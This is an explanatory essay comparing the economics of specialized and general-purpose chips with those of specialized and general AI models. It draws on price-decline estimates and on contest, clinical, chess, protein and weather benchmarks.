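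Google went further than Nvidia by designing a chip that could only run neural networks, the programs used in deep learning, and could not train them. It had calculated in 2013 that if people used its voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data-centre capacity. It designed the chip, its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months, at an estimated cost of tens of millions of dollars. Yazdanbakhsh says the TPU performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt when running networks. Google claimed that the second version, which could also train networks, was eight times as fast as leading graphics processors. Nvidia replied that Google had compared it with an older generation of graphics processors.

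Both companies' newer chips now sell in very large numbers. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $96.2 billion, including $89 billion from data centres. The AI developer Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Amazon announced the same month that it had built a cluster for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips. These quantities far exceed every threshold the purchase model gives for a tenfold advantage.

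### The graphics processor as the new mass-produced rival

A graphics processor is specialized compared with an Intel server chip, but it has many of the features that once favoured the microprocessor. Games, AI, climate models and molecular simulations all run on it. Revenue from all these uses helps fund each new version, and programmers have written a lot of software for it. A company that designs a narrower AI chip therefore faces much the same problem competing with Nvidia as Symbolics did competing with Intel and Sun.

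Recent comparisons suggest that the narrower chips have modest leads. Amazon says Trainium2 offers 30% to 40% better performance for the price than the graphics-processor systems it rented out at the time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in November 2025 that Google's latest TPU cost Google about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200 and had about 10% less peak speed, which works out to 1.6 times as much peak computing per dollar. Amazon sells its own chips and SemiAnalysis's figure is an outside estimate, so neither comparison is as reliable as a test by independent users on identical work.

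Epoch AI has estimated that the performance per dollar of AI chips improves by about 30% a year. At that rate, a 1.6-fold lead lasts 1.8 years and a 1.4-fold lead 1.3 years. Google and Amazon can keep such small leads only if they keep releasing new chips. Amazon launched Trainium2 in December 2024 and its successor a year later, which is about the pace it needs to stay ahead.

Google and Amazon also avoid much of Nvidia's markup when they use their own chips, an advantage the purchase model leaves out because it treats markups as equal. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in its 2025 financial year, so customers paid about four times what the products cost to make.

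Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose Nvidia's chip costs $7,500 to make and sells for $30,000, and a cloud company spends $500 million designing a chip with the same speed and manufacturing cost. If the performance per dollar of graphics processors improves by 30% a year, it averages 1.77 times its starting level over four years, so the company's own chip must cost less than $30,000/1.77, or about $17,000. After manufacturing, that leaves about $9,500 per chip to cover the design, so the project breaks even at roughly 53,000 chips. A company on Amazon's scale could easily reach that number, even though its chip is no faster than Nvidia's. But Nvidia could take away most of the benefit by cutting its prices. Sun had much thinner margins and could not have cut its prices to the same extent.

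A few start-ups have made much more specialized chips. Etched announced one in 2024 that runs only transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Etched claimed that eight of its chips would produce more than 500,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, about 20 times as many as eight Nvidia H100s. Taalas went further in 2026 with a chip that has a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. The company claimed a speed of about 17,000 tokens per second for each user.

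If Etched's twentyfold lead were real and its chip sold at the same price as Nvidia's, the lead would last about 11 years at 30% annual improvement. The bigger danger is a change in the models. Yazdanbakhsh warns that a chip designed for the transformers of 2020 might not suit those of 2025, which may handle much longer texts or use a different form of attention. Attention is the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another. Etched's customers would lose their advantage if developers abandoned transformers, while Taalas's customers could lose theirs as soon as they wanted a better model. Taalas's chip therefore has to pay for itself within the useful life of one model.

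## Whether the economics of chips carries over to AI models

A general AI model is trained on broad data and used for many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A specialized model is built or tuned for one task or field, such as translation or reading X-rays. The history of chips suggests an argument about which kind will win:

1. A general model has more users than any specialized one.
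2. More users bring in more money, which pays for faster improvement.
3. A product that improves faster eventually overtakes any specialist's lead.
4. General models will therefore take over most of the work that specialized models do.

For microprocessors, the three premises were roughly true from about 1985 to 2005. But the argument also relied on three other facts about chips, none of which obviously carries over to AI models. A specialized chip cost more per copy because few buyers shared its design cost. Its maker could rarely afford to redesign it as often as Intel redesigned its chips. And a microprocessor could already do the specialized chip's work, only more slowly.

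### Similar arguments by Sutton and Hooker

Hooker (2020) applies the third premise to hardware in *The Hardware Lottery*, writing that in the decades of rapid progress, the next generation of general-purpose chips could quickly cancel the benefit of a specialized one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how fast AI performance is getting cheaper, which is the rate the argument needs. Its coauthor Neil Thompson also wrote the chip study with Spanuth. Neither work concludes that general models will displace specialized ones.

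Sutton (2019) makes the best-known argument that sounds like this one, but it is about something else. In *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that methods that can use ever more computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. In a speech-recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, for example, teams that programmed in what they knew about words and the human vocal tract lost to teams whose statistical programs did much more computation. Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed, while Moore's law delivers far more of it within a few years.

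In Sutton's essay, "general" describes a method, not a product. A program that learns Go by playing against itself uses a general method, but it can only play Go. Sutton's chess example, Deep Blue, ran on special hardware. A company could accept everything in the essay and still train a separate model for each field, as long as each model learned from large amounts of data. Sutton's argument is only a case against specialized systems whose lead depends on hand-written rules, like the expert systems that people once ran on Lisp machines.

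Hooker concludes that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying the large tables of numbers that neural networks use. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

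Chips that suit today's neural networks can also hold back other designs. Capsule networks, an alternative computer vision design, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on graphics processors and Google's TPUs. A specialized model therefore benefits from the same cheap hardware as general models if it uses the same kind of network, but not if it needs a different kind of computation. If general models beat a specialized model that needs different computation, the result is weak evidence that generality was the reason.

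### Drexler's case for specialized services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each suited to its own tasks, which together could do anything a single general system could. One of these services would be developing new services. He was mainly concerned with safety, but much of his case is about efficiency.

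Drexler argued that no single service needs every skill. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little knowledge in common, so a developer would gain little by putting their day-to-day work into one system. Optimizing a system for a limited task also reduces the resources it spends on anything else, much as a chip designer leaves out circuits that a task never uses. Drexler pointed out that networks can also specialize internally. In one translation system, a component sent each piece of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, which came to handle different features of the text during training.

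Language models have weakened Drexler's claim that "generality is a challenge, not a default". He doubted that training one system on very different tasks would bring a compelling advantage. A month after his report appeared, OpenAI published GPT-2, and its successors could translate, summarize, answer questions and write programs without a separate model for each. They learned these skills through a single task, predicting text of every kind.

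His point about wasted resources has held up better. Many general models now use the same "mixture of experts" design as that translation system, so they run only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among models anyone can download, mixture-of-experts models make up a large share of those with the best performance for their price at moderate and high cost levels. They caution that such models are often newer and may have other advantages. Still, the design lets a developer sell one general product that does some of its work like a set of specialists.

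Drexler also noted that a developer can spread the cost of training over every copy of a system, so with $N$ copies the cost per copy is $1/N$ of the total. The same arithmetic applies to chips, and on its own it favours the model with the most users, so Drexler's many services can compete only if each is cheap to make.

### Do more users lead to faster improvement?

Large and small developers have competed before, in machine translation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho et al., 2023) describes a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google, whose translation system had learned from more than a trillion words, using over a thousand processor cores, and beat every rival by a wide margin. Each doubling of the training data raised its accuracy by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size required twice as much additional data as the last. Many academic researchers feared that their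 work had become pointless.

Large commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English for several years, until an academic group with modest hardware clearly won in 2013. By then computers were cheaper, and a free program called KenLM could efficiently train the large language models of that period. Google's spending had given it a real lead, but other groups now had the means to catch up. Saphra and colleagues hope the same will happen with today's models, although they note that these models' computing needs have grown much faster than Moore's law.

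This weakens the second premise more than it would for chips. A Lisp machine company could buy a microprocessor but could not use Intel's factories and designs to make a better one. A small AI developer can download and modify an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer has published the numbers set during training. The large developer's spending then improves the small developer's product too.

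Extra computing power also helps little where data are scarce. Google's system at first translated only between Arabic and English, and Saphra and colleagues write that machine translation remains impossible for most of the world's 7,000 or so languages. They also write that developers cannot easily collect legally protected medical records. As with McCalpin's memory bandwidth, the mass market may not pay for what an unusual buyer needs. A hospital group with its own records might therefore keep a lead for years in a field where general models improve slowly.

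### The cost of making a specialist

Training a leading general model costs at least as much as designing a chip. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

Tuning an existing model is far cheaper. The developer continues training it on a much smaller set of examples, perhaps a few thousand questions and answers from one field. In 2023 researchers at Stanford tuned a small Meta model to follow instructions for less than $600, including the cost of generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model. That figure excludes the researchers' salaries, and the tuned model didn't specialize in any field. A serious medical or legal model needs experts to write examples and check answers, which can cost much more than the computing. But even a $1 million project would cost only 1% of Altman's figure.

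Specialized chips had a higher fixed cost per copy than general-purpose ones. With AI models, a specialized model tuned from an existing general one is often cheaper to make, because someone else has already paid to train the general model on grammar, facts and programming. If the specialized model is also smaller, it costs less to run. This advantage disappears when a developer has to train a specialized model from scratch, for example because the data are protein structures or radar signals that no existing model handles well. The economics are then closer to those of chips.

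### How long a price lead lasts

Gundlach and colleagues collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what it cost to run each model on three tests: difficult science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering. They multiplied the number of tokens a model used by the lowest price any provider charged per token. After excluding every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, they estimated that the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year.

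If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of $F$ each year, the race formula applies with $F$ in place of $1+g$. A specialist that starts $s$ times cheaper and never changes keeps its lead for $t = \ln s / \ln F$ years. A tenfold price lead lasts 1.4 years if prices fall by a factor of 5 each year, and one year if they fall by a factor of 10. The same lead would have lasted 5.5 years when microprocessors were improving fastest.

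Rates of decline varied widely around this average. The price of the highest scores on the science test fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the price of the lowest scores by a factor of only 1.7. A tenfold lead would last about eight months at the first rate and more than four years at the second. For software engineering, the price fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year, based on only 21 price observations. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 32, so the price may have risen.

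Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower price decline and shows that the result depends heavily on the method. One common method follows the price of each model over time, so it misses the gain when a better model arrives at the old price, as the official price index for microprocessors once did with chips. From January 2025 to July 2026, this method gives a decline of only 7% a year. At that rate, a tenfold lead would last 33 years.

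Zhu's alternative combines scores from many tests into one measure of capability and estimates the price of a token at constant capability. His main estimate is a fall of about 40% a year, or 0.51 in natural logarithms, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. At that rate, a tenfold lead lasts 2.3/0.51, or 4.5 years. His central estimates range from 0.34 to 0.89, depending on how he handles measurement error and which tests he trusts. Removing six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them enough to cut the estimated rate of decline by more than half under two of his three methods.

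Gundlach and colleagues count the extra tokens that newer models use, which should make the price decline they measure slower than Zhu's, so token counts don't explain the difference. Part of the difference arises because they track the cheapest models, while Zhu covers the whole market. When Zhu looks only at the cheapest fairly capable models, prices fall by factors of 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the capability required, still well below 5. Different tests and dates probably explain the rest. Zhu finds no clear decline from January to July 2026.

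A customer with a fixed task wants the cheapest model that can do it and pays for every token, so Gundlach's measure is closer to what a specialist has to compete with. But Zhu's data are more recent, and he found no clear trend when he tried to measure the cost of a completed task. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that this cost has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, which he cannot test with his own data. A reasonable estimate is therefore that a tenfold lead lasts about one to seven years.

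The decline is also uneven. Half of the total fall in Zhu's main index came in two months, February and September 2025, and new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano caused much of it. A specialist may keep its whole lead for months and then lose most of it when a rival releases one cheap model.

### Is a short lead worth paying for?

A lead of one year can be enough if the specialist is cheap to make. Suppose a firm would spend $B$ dollars a year on a general model at today's price, and a specialist does the same work equally well for $B/s$. The general model's price falls smoothly at a continuous rate $r = \ln F$, and the specialist's stays constant. The firm's total saving until the prices meet is

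$$\int_0^{t}\left(Be^{-ru} - \frac{B}{s}\right)du = \frac{B}{r}\left(1 - \frac{1}{s} - \frac{\ln s}{s}\right)$$

For a tenfold lead, the expression in brackets is 0.67. If prices fall by a factor of 5 each year, $r$ is 1.61, so the total saving is $0.42B$. A firm with a yearly bill of $1 million can therefore spend up to about $420,000 to build the specialist. The table gives the result for other rates.

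| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Life of a tenfold lead | Most worth spending, per $1 million of yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, slowest | 1.4 times | 6.8 years | $1,970,000 |
| Zhu, main | 1.7 times | 4.5 years | $1,310,000 |
| Zhu, fastest | 2.4 times | 2.6 years | $750,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5 times | 1.4 years | $420,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10 times | 1.0 year | $290,000 |
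| Gundlach and colleagues, top science scores | 31 times | 0.7 years | $200,000 |

If the price of general models falls fivefold each year, a specialized model that costs $10,000 to tune pays for itself if the firm's bill for the general model is at least $24,000 a year. For a specialized model that costs $30 million, the design cost in Thompson and Spanuth's chip model, the bill must be at least $72 million a year. Very few firms spend that much on one narrow task. Fast improvement in general models therefore threatens expensive specialized models much more than cheap ones, which firms can treat as disposable.

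### Specialists that improve with the general models

A specialized model gets cheaper to run as chips improve, even if nobody changes its software, and the comparison so far has left this out. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that the performance per dollar of graphics processors used for machine learning doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. If the specialized model's running cost falls at that rate, its tenfold lead over a general model whose price falls by a factor of 5 a year lasts 1.8 years instead of 1.4.

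More importantly, a specialized model's developer can tune the next general model in the same way, reusing most of the data, tests and instructions. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year among open-weight models and 5.3 among all models. A specialist whose owner always moved to the latest open-weight model would therefore improve nearly as fast as its competitors. By the formula for two moving rivals, its tenfold lead would last 16 years. In mathematics, where the rates were 4.7 and 11.7, it would last only 2.5 years. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so neither figure is a forecast. But how long the lead lasts depends on the difference between the two rates, which can be small even when both are very high.

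This calculation assumes that tuning always brings the same proportional benefit, but the benefit may shrink as general models improve. If a general model already answers 99% of a firm's questions correctly, tuning can improve only the remaining 1% of answers, though it may still let the firm use a smaller, cheaper model.

In 1990s supercomputers such as Cray's T3D and Thinking Machines' CM-5, commodity chips supplied most of the improvement, and the specialized makers added what their customers needed. A medical AI firm can likewise keep its medical records, tests and links to hospital software separate from the general model it uses, and replace the model when a better one appears.

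A firm that tunes a general AI model also has the same weaknesses as the companies that built supercomputers from commodity microprocessors. Thinking Machines had to wait for Sun's chips, and its rivals could buy equally good ones. Similarly, the AI firm has no advantage over a competitor with the same model and similar data. Its supplier may also enter the market itself, as Intel did when it built supercomputers from its own microprocessors. Open-weight models offer some protection, since the firm can keep using its downloaded copy even if the developer raises its prices or stops selling the model.

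A tuned model differs from these computers in one way: tuning changes the general model itself, whereas Cray did not alter the Alpha chips it bought from DEC. The developer therefore has to repeat the tuning and testing for each new version of the model. Some firms instead leave the model unchanged and give it instructions, documents and software tools, which makes it much more like a purchased chip. Specialized products then survive even if specialized models disappear.

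### Tasks that a general model cannot do

The most fundamental difference between chips and AI models is that a general-purpose chip can run any program that fits in its memory, though more slowly than a chip designed for the job. Intel's 4004 was slow at Busicom's calculator instructions, but it gave the right answers. Specialized and general chips therefore competed almost entirely on speed and price, and a customer who waited long enough could count on the general chip to catch up.

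A general AI model may give a wrong answer, and a lower price does not correct it. Suppose each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$. If the user can recognize a correct answer and try again after a failure, the expected cost of a success is $c/q$. At 10 cents an attempt and a success rate of 50%, a success costs 20 cents on average, but if the model never succeeds, lowering the price does not help.

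Often the user cannot tell. If each unnoticed mistake costs $L$, the expected cost of a task is

$$c + (1-q)L$$

Suppose a general model costs 10 cents per task and is right 95% of the time, while a specialist costs $1 and is right 99% of the time. If each mistake costs $50, the average cost per task, including mistakes, is $2.60 for the general model and $1.50 for the specialist, so the specialist is the better choice despite its higher price. Even if the general model's price fell to 1 cent, its average cost would still be $2.51. To match the specialist at that price, it would have to be right about 97% of the time. The race formula can't predict when that will happen, because it assumes that both products do the task equally well.

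Chips had this problem to some extent, since a late weather forecast is also a failure, but faster chips solved it predictably. AI models can lack a skill for years until a new release has it, or remain unreliable in fields with little training data. The owner of a specialized model therefore finds it harder to predict when a general model will catch up.

The newest capabilities are expensive at first. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because developers used larger models and longer chains of reasoning. But the price of achieving the highest scores then fell the fastest. A specialized model for a very hard task may therefore have no general competitor at first, then an expensive one, and soon afterwards a cheap one.

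General models can also get around their weaknesses by calling other software. A language model that is poor at long division can use a calculator, and one that cannot predict the shape of a protein can pass the question to a program that can. This resembles Drexler's proposal for matching each request to the most suitable service, with a new service trained when none fits. It is also like an ordinary computer with an accelerator beside its main processor. A general model could have by far the most users and still send some of their hardest work to specialized programs.

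## General and specialized AI models in direct comparison

In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a language model for finance from scratch. BloombergGPT had 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and about half of its roughly 700 billion training tokens came from financial documents. Within months Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, a general model. GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of questions about the figures in company reports, and BloombergGPT 43%. But GPT-4 had almost certainly used far more computing power in training, so the result does not show whether financial data helps a model of a given size. Most later comparisons have the same problem.

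### Programming contests

OpenAI could make a closer comparison because its specialist and its general model came from one family. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company prepared o1-ioi, a version of its general model o1, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI gave o1 extra training on programming problems, and its engineers wrote a strategy for the contest:

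1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem.
2. Other software ran them on 256 test inputs and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs.
3. A scoring formula, which the engineers had adjusted on problems from earlier Olympiads, ranked the groups.
4. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

OpenAI's later general model, o3, had no such strategy. The testers collected 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. A gold medal required about 360 of 600 points.

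| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, with 50 programs picked at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, with the hand-written strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, with no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | 395.64 |

The tuned model had written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the strategy couldn't pick them out. In training, o3 had developed its own way of checking. It often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' answers.

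Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, show the separate effects of training and strategy. The general o1 model was rated 1673. Extra training raised its rating to 1807, and adding the full strategy raised it to 2214, a total gain of 541 points. The next general model, o3, was rated 2724, which is 1051 points above o1 and almost twice the gain from specialization.

OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and on more recent data, so the experiment can't show that a general model beats a specialized one trained with the same computing power. OpenAI also tested its own models, o1-ioi during the contest and o3 afterwards. Leaked questions probably don't explain o3's score, because the contest took place after o3's training data ended and OpenAI searched for copies of the problems. OpenAI published that score only five months after the contest, which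 shows how short a specialist's lead can be.

Contest-specific methods still help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold standard on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model, using a clustering and submission strategy much like the one OpenAI had dropped. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also specialized the model by training it on contest problems. This training raised its single-attempt score from 130 to 291, and five rounds of correcting its own programs raised that to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. The problems had been public for a year, so leakage is a bigger concern than in OpenAI's test.

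### The Mathematical Olympiad

Google DeepMind made a similar change, from specialized systems to a general model, between the 2024 and 2025 International Mathematical Olympiads. In 2024 it used two specialized systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. In 2025 it used a version of Deep Think, a mode of its general Gemini model that explores several lines of reasoning at once. These details are from Luong and Lockhart (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

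| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Computing time | Two to three days | Within the contest's 4.5-hour limit |
| Questions | Experts translated them into formal languages | Official wording |
| Answers | Formal proofs, which experts translated back | Proofs in ordinary language |

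The scores differ by a single problem, and the problems were different each year. The improvements in time and format are more impressive, since the general model needed neither the extra days nor the translators. Google had given this version of Gemini further training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions, and some hints about Olympiad problems, so it is more accurate to call the 2025 system a general model with some specialization. The contest's coordinators graded the answers without checking how the system worked, and Google did not publish the amount of computation used in either year.

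General models have since gone further, at least by their makers' accounts. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) cites a perfect 42 on the 2026 problems for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, graded by Anthropic itself. The formal systems keep one advantage that the scores don't reflect, because a computer can verify a Lean proof while a proof in English needs an expert reader. Google was still developing these systems in 2025 and expected to combine them with language models.

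### Clinical products

In medicine, two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors that answers from the medical literature. One, published in *Nature Medicine*, began as a preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) reports that the published version compared OpenEvidence and a rival product, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 500 questions from two public tests, MedQA and HealthBench. A panel of three AI models judged the answers, and the general models won on both tests.

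These tests had an obvious weakness, because the general models may have seen the questions and answers in training. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer complained of "fundamental flaws" in the first draft. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three doctors from a group of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models won again.

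*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. Physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. Physicians judged OpenEvidence, the specialized tool, more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, with the rest tied. Averaged across the three general models, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points for accuracy and 39 for the quality of its sources.

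The study's questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers did not work for the company and analysed the results themselves. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed finished the survey. The margins were smaller among physicians without an OpenEvidence account. Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

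Each side therefore won on questions from its own users, since the 100 real queries in the *Nature Medicine* study came from a hospital's ChatGPT system. Doctors may well take different kinds of questions to different tools, but this could explain only part of the disagreement, because both studies also used HealthBench and still disagreed. Newer general models don't explain it either, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges are a more likely cause. When Feng and colleagues asked AI models to repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. But this explanation is also incomplete, because the AI judges mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best.

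In a third test, *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, blinded raters at several centres preferred the general model ChatGPT-5 Thinking to two specialized products, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, the latter a certified medical device in the European Union. None of these studies measured whether patients did better. The conflicting results suggest that the products are so close in quality that the choice of questions and judges determines which one ranks first.

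### What medical tuning adds

A product like OpenEvidence combines a model with a search system and a layout for doctors, so its results are weak evidence about the value of a specialized model. Comparing a tuned model with the general model it came from is more informative, because the two have the same size and design.

MedGemma is a version of Gemma, Google's small open-weight model, tuned for medicine. *MedMeta* (2026) asked both models to write the conclusions of medical reviews. When the models received the relevant studies, neither the experts nor the AI judges found a significant difference between them. When the models had to rely on memory, the AI judges rated MedGemma higher. A good search system could therefore replace most of the tuning for this task.

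Tuning can also make a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a medical version of it. The medical version did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was overconfident about medical terms. The tuning seemed to make the model rely too heavily on a few components without reorganizing what it knew. This is only one pair of small models, but it is a reason not to assume that a medical model gives better medical answers.

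MedGemma's standing also depends on the test. In *From Small to Large* (2026), which used established multiple-choice questions, its 27-billion-parameter version beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), which used a test designed to keep its questions out of training data, MedGemma scored 5.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%. *LiveMedBench* credits medical models with doing well for their size, because MedGemma roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 6.4%. But Qwen3-14B, a general model about half MedGemma's size, scored 15.4%.

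The case for medical tuning is stronger with images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* introduced MedGemma and reported that it beat much larger general models on some image tasks. Its smallest version cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive competitor. If the price of general models at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, that gap would close in 2.7 to 3.9 years. This is an upper estimate, since a buyer would compare MedGemma with the cheapest general model that could do the job. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) also found that specialist models often led on the types of image they had trained on, but that general models were a reasonable alternative on rare types.

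Outside medicine, *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on experimental science. Four science-tuned models averaged 25.0%, while 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The groups also differed in size and training, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of tuning itself.

### Small models for fixed tasks

Tuned models do best when the task is narrow and the right answer depends on rules that a general model has never seen. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), models sorted documents into 51 subcategories. A tuned version of Qwen 3.5 27B, small enough to run on an organization's own computers, beat leading general models by 15 to 20 percentage points.

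Most of the gain from tuning came from using only subcategories on the permitted list. Tuning improved this by 29.2 points over the untuned Qwen, and improved the choice of broad category by 8.7 points. GPT-5 also produced subcategory names that were not on the list. Software that allows only listed names could prevent some of these errors without tuning. On documents from outside the project, the tuned model's lead over the general models fell to 7.4 points, so more than half of that lead depended on material similar to the examples in the main test.

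*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compares models that differ even more in size. A model with 0.1 billion parameters, tuned on one hospital's records, sorted patients' requests better than a general model with 7 billion. The comparison was unequal because only the small model was tuned on the hospital's data. But HuatuoGPT-II, a medical language model, also did worse than the small model, which suggests that training on this hospital's records was more useful for the task than broader medical training.

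A tuned model can also compete on harder questions. *FrontierMat* (2026) tested models on materials research problems. Tuning raised the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, from 36.7% to 55.4%. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 53.7%, with a 95% interval from 48.9% to 58.4%, so the two effectively tied. The same team wrote the test and tuned the model, and the training examples may have resembled the test questions. Still, a model that matches a leading general model and is much cheaper to run would be valuable to a materials company.

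These specialists all began as general models. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, compares fine-tuning a general model with training a model on specialized text from the beginning. When researchers built ConfliBERT for texts about political conflict, the best general alternative had been trained on only about 3.3 billion tokens and lacked much of the field's vocabulary. Newer general models were trained on far more text, and the advantage of a purpose-built model has shrunk. The guide recommends fine-tuning the latest general model instead of building a new specialist every few years.

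### Chess, proteins and weather

In chess, the specialist's lead is enormous. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating. If a player's rating is $d$ points below the opponent's, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

*LLM CHESS* (2025) rated the best general model it tested, o3 on a low reasoning setting, at about 758 Elo. Computer rating lists put Stockfish, a free chess program, above 3600. The scales aren't identical, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap of more than 2,800 points. A player rated just 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 0.09 per game, where a win counts as 1.

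Language models can play much better chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a Llama model on chess alone and estimated its rating at 2630, which is grandmaster strength. It also cites an estimate of 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older general model than o3. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to continue the written record of a game, which is easier than the multi-step exchange in *LLM CHESS*, so its rating is hard to compare with o3's. Still, the two ratings are no evidence that a model's chess improves automatically as its general reasoning does. *Game Arena* (2026) compared ten leading general models from February 2026, using Stockfish to judge the quality of their moves, and found large differences between them.

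Protein structure prediction has a fairer test. Every two years, the organizers of a contest called CASP collect protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and ask entrants to predict them from the proteins' chemical sequences. The answers therefore can't be in anyone's training data. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020, and leading entries in 2024 still built on AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins and predicts each atom's position in space. Ordinary text contains very little of the information needed to learn this task.

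In weather forecasting, specialized AI models compete mainly with physics programs that run on supercomputers. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their model GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European physics forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single Google TPU chip. The European forecasting centre began running its own AI model alongside the physics program in February 2025.

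Generality can help within the field. Cristian Bodnar and colleagues described Microsoft's Aurora in 2025. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. The tuned language models were developed in a similar way, but Aurora's underlying model covers only the atmosphere and the sea.

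### General models that use specialists

Letting a general model run a specialist's software can improve results far more than switching between general models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that the best single general model averaged 97.6% of the top score on each of 14 tests, so choosing the best general model for every task would add only 2.4 points.

When a specialized system can do a whole task, a general model can do no better than pass on its answer. Chess is an example. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), the chess engine Stockfish proposed moves of varying quality and a general model chose among them. Over 20 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished about level with a version of Stockfish limited to an Elo rating of 2200. Random choices from the same kind of list lost badly to a much weaker version, so Gemini's judgement contributed something. But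 always playing Stockfish's first suggestion would almost certainly have been stronger.

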